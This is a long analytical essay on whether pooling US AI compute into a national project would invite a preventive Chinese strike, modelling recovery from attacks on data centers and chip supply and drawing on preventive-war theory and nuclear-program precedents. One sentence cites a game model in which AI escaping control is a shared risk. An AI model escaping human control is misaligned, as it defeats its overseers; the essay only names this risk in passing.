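Leasing base land to commercial companies could make a project look more military without making it much safer. A rival would see an AI campus on an American base, with a power plant that supports the troops and perhaps some military computing inside. It might give little weight to the separate gate for the tenants' workers or the lack of air defenses. If the government wants the land only for power and permits, it could reduce a rival's suspicion by keeping military work in separate buildings and publishing who uses the rest. If it wants protection, it would have to restore the security standards dropped in July 2025 and pay for the walls, spares and air defenses that the present leases leave out.

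## How long destroying data centers would delay a rival

Walls, air defenses and spare parts limit how much an attack destroys. A rival deciding whether to attack must also consider how soon the target could replace what it lost. AI compute is growing so fast that replacing it could take only months.

### Two ways to recover

Suppose a country has C₀ of compute today and expects it to grow as C₀e^(gt), doubling every (ln 2)/g. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. If growth is steady, total capacity doubles at the same rate. Now suppose an attack destroys a share f of the country's chips.

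If new chips keep arriving on the original schedule, the country has C₀(e^(gt) − f) after time t. It gets back to C₀ after

t = ln(1 + f) / g

A country that lost 90% of its chips (f = 0.9) would need 0.93 doubling times, or a little over eight months, to regain its current compute. Even if it lost every chip, it would need only one doubling time, because it expects to add as much compute in the next nine months as it has now. It would still be behind its original schedule, but the lag would shrink. After a 90% loss, it would be about six months behind after one year and two months behind after two.

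Recovery is much slower if growth depends on what survived, perhaps because income from existing data centers pays for new ones. The country then has (1 − f)C₀e^(gt), and it stays behind its original schedule by

ln(1/(1 − f)) / g

For f = 0.9, this permanent lag is 3.3 doubling times, or 30 months. A faster-growing developer would lose less time. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the same loss would mean a lag of 20 months.

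Destroying the five largest American sites, which hold about 16% of the country's AI compute, would delay the United States by roughly two months under either assumption. The two estimates differ greatly only when an attack destroys most of a country's chips.

The first assumption is more realistic for hardware, because an attack on data centers leaves the chip factories intact. Replacement chips are also better than the ones they replace. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of its Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. The second assumption is more realistic if the attack also scares off investors or damages the chip factories.

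### A model of strikes on the United States and China

A 2026 model applies similar reasoning to the United States and China in much more detail. Delaney, who reviewed the arguments for and against MAIM, mentored the researcher who built the model.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a better algorithm needs half as many calculations to reach the same ability, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. The model's targets correspond to two milestones from the AI Futures Project: a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence.

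The other inputs are a forecast of the world's chips, Epoch AI's data on who has them and where, and the AI Futures Project's model of how research improves algorithms. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute. Its share falls to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming the US partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips. An attack removes chips, which also slows the research that improves algorithms. The delay is how much later the country reaches the target than it would have without the attack.

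The researcher ran three kinds of scenario:

| Scenario | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Destroys 50 to 90% of existing compute, or attacks chip production alone | Very little delay from the first; a peak delay nearly ten times as long from the second |
| Medium | Does both at once | A peak delay not much longer than from attacking production alone, but the attack stays effective until later |
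| Maximal | Does both, then keeps destroying 90% of new compute every month | The longest delays |

The maximal scenario is so much more effective partly because it leaves the rival with few new chips. If damaged factories produce a tenth of the planned chips and the attacker destroys nine tenths of those, only 1% of the planned chips survive. Each further loss of chips also slows research more than the last. If research speed rose with the square root of compute, a lab that lost half its chips would keep 71% of its speed, but one that lost 99% would keep only 10%. Such a campaign would mean a long war and make peace talks much harder.

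The researcher estimates that extensive attacks would delay a country by roughly one to five years. In the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years, because by then algorithms are improving quickly enough to make up for many missing chips. A country determined to continue would eventually succeed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also doubts that a state could eliminate a rival's AI program, and says it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

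The estimate depends on forecasts of chip production and automated research, and nobody has yet seen how fast automated research would go. It is more useful for comparing kinds of attack than for predicting a date.

### How many sites, and who could reach them

The researcher expects an effective attack to involve at least several dozen targets, including data centers and chip factories. That is far fewer than the hundreds that the RAND critics of MAIM had in mind, and it may be too low for the US today. In September 2026 the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database, only three of them Chinese, held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Even if the other 83 were all American, they would hold only about 60% of US compute, so destroying 90% of US compute would probably mean attacking well over a hundred sites. The researcher's lower estimate depends on companies continuing to put most of their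 new chips into a few enormous campuses.

A centralized project could reduce the number of sites an attacker would need to destroy much further. If it kept 90% of the country's compute on three campuses, destroying those three would cause the damage described in the 90% scenario.

The researcher thinks a Chinese strike on American compute would be almost infeasible, while an American strike on Chinese compute would be very difficult but less so. China would have more targets to hit, and its armed forces are less able than America's to operate far from home. Attacking the chip supply would also hurt China, because many of its own AI chips are Nvidia products that it imports or smuggles. If the US retaliated in kind, China could end up further behind than before.

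The effect of a delay depends on the gap between the two countries. Pimpale's online essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* puts the US lead at about seven months. A 12-month delay to the US would therefore put China about five months ahead if China's program were unharmed. If retaliation also delayed China by 12 months, it would still be about seven months behind.

### Why attacks on chip supply matter more early than late

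If a country's compute doubles every nine months, then three years before finishing its project it has only a sixteenth of the chips it will need. Destroying its data centers at that point matters far less than stopping the factories that will make the other 94%. Three months before the end, the country already has 79% of the chips it will need, so destroying its data centers matters much more.

The worked example can include this effect. If a share k of planned deliveries still arrives after an attack, the country's compute is

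C₀[1 − f + k(e^(gt) − 1)]

In the long run the lag approaches ln(1/k)/g, however many chips the attacker destroyed at the start. With a nine-month doubling time, an attack would postpone the date on which the country had enough compute to finish by these amounts:

| Time left before the attack | 90% of chips destroyed, deliveries continue | Chips intact, deliveries fall by 90% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
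| 3 years | Less than 1 month | 29 months | 30 months |
| 9 months | 5 months | 22 months | 30 months |
| 3 months | 7 months | 14 months | 30 months |
| None: it already has enough | 8 months | No delay | 30 months |

These figures match the pattern in the strike model. Attacking chip production is very effective early on but useless at the end, while attacking data centers becomes more useful as the end approaches. Doing both works at any stage. The table leaves out better algorithms, which would shorten every delay, and it assumes that chip production never recovers.

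pimpale expects that losing TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all AI chips, would deprive the US of new ones for several years, until the company's Arizona factories were fully developed. The US might also lose practical knowledge that TSMC's engineers have never written down. But both the US and China are building up domestic production, and pimpale thinks each will probably have a complete domestic supply chain by 2030. After that, a crisis over Taiwan would slow either country much less.

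China could also put pressure on supplies without attacking anything. Lawfare reports that China has acted aggressively against sensitive American supply chains in response to US technology restrictions, and suggests that it might do more if it thought an American breakthrough was near. According to the write-up of the strike model, restrictions on rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates, would probably do less damage than losing chips, because the US could buy more from Australia and Canada or loosen its environmental rules on mining.

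An attack on chip production would therefore be most effective early, when a government has the least reason to launch it. Three years before superintelligence, intelligence agencies would have little evidence that it was coming, and cutting off the world's advanced chips would cause an economic crisis reaching far beyond AI. By the time the evidence was convincing, most of the necessary chips could already be in data centers.

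A late attack also can't take away abilities the developer already has. pimpale points out that destroying data centers interferes mainly with training new models, because running an existing one takes far less compute. A country with a safe copy of its best model could keep using it on its remaining chips for military planning or hacking, though running 100,000 AI researchers would take many more chips.

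### Whether the money would continue

The strike model assumes that the victim's government will pay whatever is needed to keep building on schedule. Its author expects private investors and insurers to be much more cautious about data centers once a foreign power has shown it will destroy them.

Using a financial model of the industry, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. At the same rate, an attack that delayed a gigawatt-scale campus by a year would cost its investors more than $5 billion, in addition to the value of whatever it destroyed.

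If investment fell by half, so that only half the planned chips arrived (k = 0.5), a country that had lost 90% of its compute would need 13 months to regain its old level, instead of eight. It would remain about nine months behind its original schedule. Factories would still produce the chips, but buyers in other countries might buy them. A government could prevent this by buying the chips itself, which might be easier to justify after an attack than before one.

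### Whether algorithms would keep improving

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a treaty limiting only compute would let AI keep improving through better algorithms, until ordinary consumer computers eventually became dangerous. A missile strike on data centers also limits only compute, and leaves the rival's researchers free to look for algorithms that need less of it.

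If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in addition to the growth in chips, the permanent lag from losing 90% of compute falls from 30 months to about 14. That estimate is too low, because it assumes algorithms would improve just as quickly with a tenth of the chips, and researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the research were automated, the loss would leave fewer chips for running the AI researchers as well as for their experiments.

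Sudden advances are harder to account for. The treaty proposal warns that progress is sometimes much faster than average, and that a different approach to AI might need far less compute than present methods. A strike intended to delay a rival by three years could then delay it by only a few months. If progress instead came mainly from ever larger training runs, losing the chips would set the rival back further than the model predicts.

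### Whether new chips would have power

The model counts destroyed compute, but damage to the electricity supply could also leave replacement chips without power. The Carnegie Endowment found that how soon a data center gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do, because projects can wait so long for permits and a grid connection. After an attack, rebuilt sites might face the same wait unless the government gave them priority.

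Suppose that a country loses 90% of its compute and cannot power any new chips for a year, but stores those that arrive. It would spend the year with a tenth of its old compute. If it could then switch on all the stored chips at once, its compute would rise to 1.6 times the old level, about six months behind schedule. It would be just as far behind at that point if it had lost the same compute but could power new chips as they arrived. The country therefore loses a year's work to the outage, which could be decisive for a project that was a few months from finishing, but its later lag is not necessarily any worse.

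Getting replacement parts could be the slowest step in rebuilding a data center. Harris and Harris expect China to delay deliveries of generators, transformers and other equipment if it thinks the US is close to superintelligence, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. They think the delays might begin before any attack and would be a warning sign that China was keeping the parts for its own data centers.

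Buying from whoever can deliver fastest would increase the risk of tampered parts. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) quotes Simeon Gilding, a former senior Australian intelligence official, on an exercise in which his team considered what a government could do if it controlled a 5G equipment supplier. The team concluded that the government could do a lot of harm without anyone noticing.

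### Whether the researchers would survive

The model also assumes that an attack kills no key staff. The effects of losing researchers could last longer than those of losing buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) found this pattern in German and Austrian science, where some departments had lost scientists to dismissal by the Nazi government and others had lost buildings to Allied bombing.

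When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary. Losing star scientists did the most harm.

AI research depends on expensive equipment far more than most science did in the 1930s, so the comparison probably understates how much hardware matters. Automation could also make individual researchers less important, but until it does, Waldinger's results are a good reason not to put a project's researchers next to its chips. Aschenbrenner's plan would move a few hundred of them to one secure location. If that location were the main campus, an attack on the buildings could also kill many of the people who knew how to rebuild the project.

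### How an attack could create a centralized project

The strike model's most surprising result is that the victim can nearly cancel out the delay from a medium attack by changing how it uses its compute. In this version of the model, the government gives the leading lab 90% of the surviving compute and of everything built later. The lab stops serving customers, which had taken 37% of its compute, and uses everything for research.

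Merging a country's surviving compute into its leading lab can more than replace the research compute the lab lost in an attack, because one lab normally has only a small part of the country's compute. Suppose the lab has 20% of the country's compute and spends 63% of that on research, or 12.6% of the national total. An attack then destroys a share f of all the country's chips. If the lab takes over the rest and spends 90% of it on research, its research compute is 0.9(1 − f) of the old national total. That is 3.6 times what it had before the attack if f is 0.5, and 71% as much if f is 0.9. The lab ends up with less research compute than before only if the attack destroys more than 86% of the country's chips.

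A weak attack could therefore help the project it was meant to stop. In the model author's example, China blockades Taiwan to slow American AI, and the alarmed US government gives most of the country's existing chips to one lab. This creates the centralized project that China wanted to prevent, and the lab could end up with more compute than if China had done nothing.

The US could not pool its chips immediately, because they belong to several companies, are spread across many sites and include competing designs that need different software. Taking nearly all of them would also cut off businesses that rely on AI. But a government under attack would have much more public support for taking them than it does now, and methods for training across distant sites would make the scattered chips more useful.

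A country that had already centralized could not make this gain again. Suppose it had given 90% of its chips to one project, which used all of them for research. An attack that destroyed 90% of the country's chips would leave the project with a tenth of its former research compute, if the government again gave it 90% of the surviving chips. The unmerged lab in the earlier example would keep 71% of its former research compute. Both would have the same number of chips after the attack, but the merged project would have lost a large head start. Commercial competition leaves a country with a reserve of compute for emergencies.

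An attack would also make the rival's project harder to stop or inspect. The model's author expects the rival to move its AI work into dispersed, hardened sites under military or intelligence control, and to seek military capabilities to prevent another attack. An attacker that wanted time for AI safety research might gain a year or two, but the rival would spend that time trying to catch up, with less interest in caution and less reason to admit inspectors.

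## Whether visible pooling would provoke a preventive attack

An attack on a rival's data centers might gain only a year or two and would leave the rival angrier and better defended. A government could still choose to attack if it expected its position to keep getting worse. Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". A state that expects to grow weaker fights while it still can, because waiting would mean facing growing demands and perhaps having to fight anyway on worse terms.

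### Why a declining state might fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

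The other reason is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, because nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may then attack even if both sides agree about who is stronger and neither misreads the other's motives. Even if it doesn't expect an invasion, it may prefer war now to the peace it would have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilize their ally Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

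In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide benefits worth 1 each year. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ this year and a higher probability, p₂, from next year on. A war costs the declining state c, and δ (less than 1) is how much it values next year's benefits relative to this year's. The rising state can offer everything this year, but from next year it will demand as much as its new strength allows. The declining state therefore does better by attacking now if

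δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a simpler version for states that care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining state fights if

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war would destroy. A war that destroyed 10% would be worth fighting to prevent a shift of more than 11 percentage points. A war that destroyed 40% would be worthwhile only if the shift were above 67 points. If war destroyed half or more, no shift would be large enough.

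A full nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what China and the United States have, so in the model neither has a reason to start one. A limited strike with a small risk of nuclear war is harder to rule out. Suppose China assigns a loss of 100 to American domination and puts the chance of it at 50% if the US project continues. An attack with a 60% chance of removing the danger would then avert an expected loss of 30. Suppose also that China would lose 10 from conventional retaliation, and that there is a 5% chance of a nuclear war in which it would lose a further 300. The expected loss from attacking is then 25, so the attack is worthwhile. If the chance of nuclear war is 10%, the expected loss rises to 40 and the attack is not worthwhile. Even at 5%, it is not worthwhile if success would only delay the project and halve the danger, because it would then avert an expected loss of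 only 15.

### Whether AI could shift power that far

In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues (September 2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would cause the kind of power shift that his theory of preventive war requires. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion despite its tiny economy. AGI would remove this protection only if it made possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense.

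A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Nobody could test such an operation, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle warheads into its enemy's territory or send them by sea. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses. Fearon therefore sees little reason to panic or strike preventively if another country is about to reach AGI first.

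Fearon's argument is convincing about invasion. But in his own theory, a declining state fights to avoid a worse peace, and China might expect a worse peace even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon replies that a nuclear-armed state can also resist coercion over its vital interests by threatening to escalate. Such threats would protect the Chinese government's survival better than its influence in Asia or its share of the world economy.

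Mueller, writing in the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. Fear of an AI-enabled first strike could push a government to act even if such a strike were impossible. But he also notes that China might not want to stop American progress. It could let the US go first, steal or copy the results, and try to use them better. An attack would then destroy work China hoped to benefit from. Mueller expects large attacks to be the easiest to deter, because their consequences are obvious, and small deniable ones to be the hardest.

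The other contributors disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how capable rivals' systems are, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. In his view, a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. He would reserve military threats for extreme violations of agreed safety standards. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the leading countries to reach each milestone at about the same time. They think even a country that was ahead would not know how long its lead would last, which should discourage dramatic moves.

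*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), another RAND study, considers three scenarios and finds a low probability of war. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A successful American project might therefore make the United States the attacker. In the closest precedent, the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although some Americans urged it to.

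Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from the RAND study that the risk of war depends on leaders believing in powerful AI, so explaining the technology to officials may make an attack more likely. Keeping officials uninformed would hardly be safer, because they might then learn about a rival's progress during a crisis.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a game in which the two sides end up sabotaging each other. But when the model includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible.

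### Nuclear programs that rivals attacked or left alone

The best historical evidence comes from countries that tried to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that an attack would probably delay the program by only a few years. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike based on their understanding of the program might have missed the most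 important facilities.

The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the US would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration made clear that it disapproved. China already had a small number of nuclear weapons, and it took the threat seriously enough to move leaders out of Beijing in October. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the two governments began border talks that month. Historians disagree about whether Moscow meant to carry out the threat or only wanted to force China to negotiate.

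On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Supporters of the raid argue that without it Iraq could have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French staff and international inspectors would have made it hard to produce any secretly. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons option before the raid but began a determined secret program only afterward. Iraq then switched to enriching uranium at sites that Israel did not know about, and the program continued until the 1991 Gulf War.

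Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor could have closed Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb while making Iraq more determined to build one, so the raid's defenders and critics may both be partly right. The critics' point is more worrying for AI, because a country that lost a data center campus could continue at sites its attacker had not found, with much stronger political support for the project.

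In September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor in eastern Syria, which American officials said North Korea had helped to build. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it, partly because US intelligence agencies had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. Israel said nothing publicly about the raid for more than a decade, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and does not appear to have rebuilt it. Such silence would be harder to maintain after a strike on a famous data center with thousands of customers.

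In the most recent case, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with attacks on Fordow and two other sites. A ceasefire followed within days, but eight months later the United States and Israel began a much larger war. In 2025 Iran had retaliated against American forces fairly cautiously, giving advance warning before it fired missiles at a base in Qatar, but in 2026 its targets included Gulf cities and Amazon's data centers. A strike that a government expects to be decisive may commit it to further attacks, each of which risks escalation.

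No country has carried out a preventive attack on the nuclear program of a state known to have nuclear weapons. Such states have been at war for other reasons, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit nuclear-capable Russian bombers without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine was defending itself in a war that had already lasted more than three years, whereas China would be starting one.

These cases probably understate the motive to attack a superintelligence project. A Chinese bomb in 1964 did not threaten America's ability to retaliate, whereas superintelligence might threaten China's ability to do so. But the cases may overstate leaders' willingness to attack, because those leaders knew what a nuclear weapon could do, while a government that bombed an AI campus would be acting on a prediction about a technology nobody had seen.

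### Delaney's 25% estimate

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence. If it does, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that China will interfere enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that the US will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%.

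The result is the chance that sabotage works as MAIM predicts, not the chance of an attack. The first two steps give a 42% chance that China interferes effectively. The third step leaves a 40% chance that the US then refuses to back down, so the chance of both, which is the most dangerous outcome, is 17%. Most of these cases might involve no missiles, because Delaney's list of possible actions begins with cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, and the likelihood falls sharply as the actions become more severe.

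Delaney describes the steps as "largely independent." Their probabilities can be multiplied even if they aren't, as long as each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people find such conditional estimates difficult to make. Delaney notes, for example, that China is less likely to interfere if it expects the US to escalate.

Suppose the 60% for the third step is an average over two equally likely situations. In one, the US looks ready to compromise, so China interferes 80% of the time and the US backs down 90% of the time. In the other, the US looks determined, and the figures are 40% and 30%. Both averages are still 60%, but the overall result rises to 29% because China mostly interferes when the US is likely to back down. If American determination instead frightened China into interfering more often, so that the 80% and 40% were swapped, the result would fall to 21%.

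Errors in the estimates themselves matter more. Lowering all three by 10 points gives 15%, and raising them by 10 points gives 39%. Delaney's figures are personal judgments, more useful for showing where people disagree than for predicting what China will do.

The first step is particularly uncertain. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of AI can become superintelligent, so they could fail to see the danger in time even with good spies. On the second step, Delaney thinks there is a strong strategic case for interfering, but that a government would find it psychologically and institutionally hard to start. A war over Taiwan would make starting easier, because the two countries would already be attacking each other.

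### How the two governments see the stakes

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper from October 2026, gives further reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The authors also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the US accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

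The objection that governments would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction weakens as AI improves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can break into a hardened test network without human help, so a defense ministry doesn't have to believe in superintelligence to worry about the next model. But the ministry may respond by building better models and defenses of its own, which is much less risky than bombing a rival project.

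American leaders talk about AI as a contest that one country will win. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a program to race to AGI, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, which a government fully committed to a race would presumably keep from its rival.

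China's public statements give little sign that it is racing to superintelligence. Its 2025 "AI Plus" plan focused on spreading AI through industry, services and government. The October 2026 paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China racing for lasting dominance originated almost entirely with people linked to the US. The paper warns that China might start racing if that story became widely accepted.

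Public statements are weak evidence about a possible attack, because a government planning sabotage would not announce it. Chinese leaders could also change their minds quickly if an American project led them to believe the stakes were higher than they had thought.

### What pooling itself would add

A merger could change Chinese leaders' minds about a preventive attack. Mueller notes that they may now doubt that Washington could control and use AGI built by a private American lab. A national project would remove much of that doubt. It would also give China a definite moment to react to, unlike gradual progress at several companies. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military, but supporters of a national project would find this hard because they would probably have to emphasize military dominance to persuade Congress to pay for it.

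Pooling would also make a preventive attack more likely if it made power shift faster. In Powell's model, bargaining fails when power shifts too much in a single period, so a merger that doubled the speed of American progress would be more provocative than one that mainly reorganized the companies. Congress could spread a merger over several years, which would leave more time for bargaining but sacrifice some of the speed the merger was meant to achieve.

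Visibility also has advantages. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who point out that large, sudden shifts in power usually come from government decisions, such as building nuclear weapons. If a rival can see a government carrying out such a decision, the threat of war may be enough to stop it. War is more likely when the rival can't tell what is happening and acts on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. On this view, a visible merger is safer than a secret one. But even if China could see the project, it would not know how capable the project's models were. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that more openness about capabilities could either calm a rival or alarm it.

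A merger alone would not reduce the number of targets, because the chips would still be at the same sites. The number would fall only if the project later moved its work to a few giant campuses. An American project would then resemble Osirak, with one or a few sites worth hitting, except that its owner would have nuclear weapons.

A single project would also give China one body to negotiate with. The head of a national project could agree to cap its compute or share its benefits, whereas no private lab can accept limits for the whole country. This would not solve Fearon's commitment problem, because a dominant United States could still break its word. But Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals gain territory in compensation. A government that controlled nearly all the country's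 AI chips could make such a concession more easily than one that had to persuade several companies.

These effects can be added to the earlier example, in which American domination would cost China 100 and retaliation had an expected cost of 25. The probabilities are again only illustrations:

| US arrangement | Chance of domination without an attack, as China sees it | Chance that an attack works | Expected loss averted |
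|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies, many sites | 30% | 20% | 6 |
| One project, same sites | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| One project, a few campuses | 50% | 60% | 30 |
| One project, a few campuses, limits China can verify | 20% | 60% | 12 |

An open attack is worthwhile only in the third row, where the project looks threatening and is easy to destroy. A merger that left the chips where they were would alarm China without giving it a good way to respond by force. Concentrating the chips would be much less dangerous if China trusted the limits on what the project could do.

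The expected loss from retaliation might differ between rows. China might expect a harsher response to an attack on a government project than to one on a company, because it would more clearly be an attack on the country. If China put the chance of nuclear war at 10% instead of 5%, the expected loss would rise to 40, and an open attack would not be justified in any row. But a strike on two or three remote campuses would kill fewer people than strikes on a hundred sites around the country, and Chinese leaders might persuade themselves that the US would accept the loss without starting a nuclear war. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1969, when China had only a few nuclear weapons, and decided not to risk an attack.
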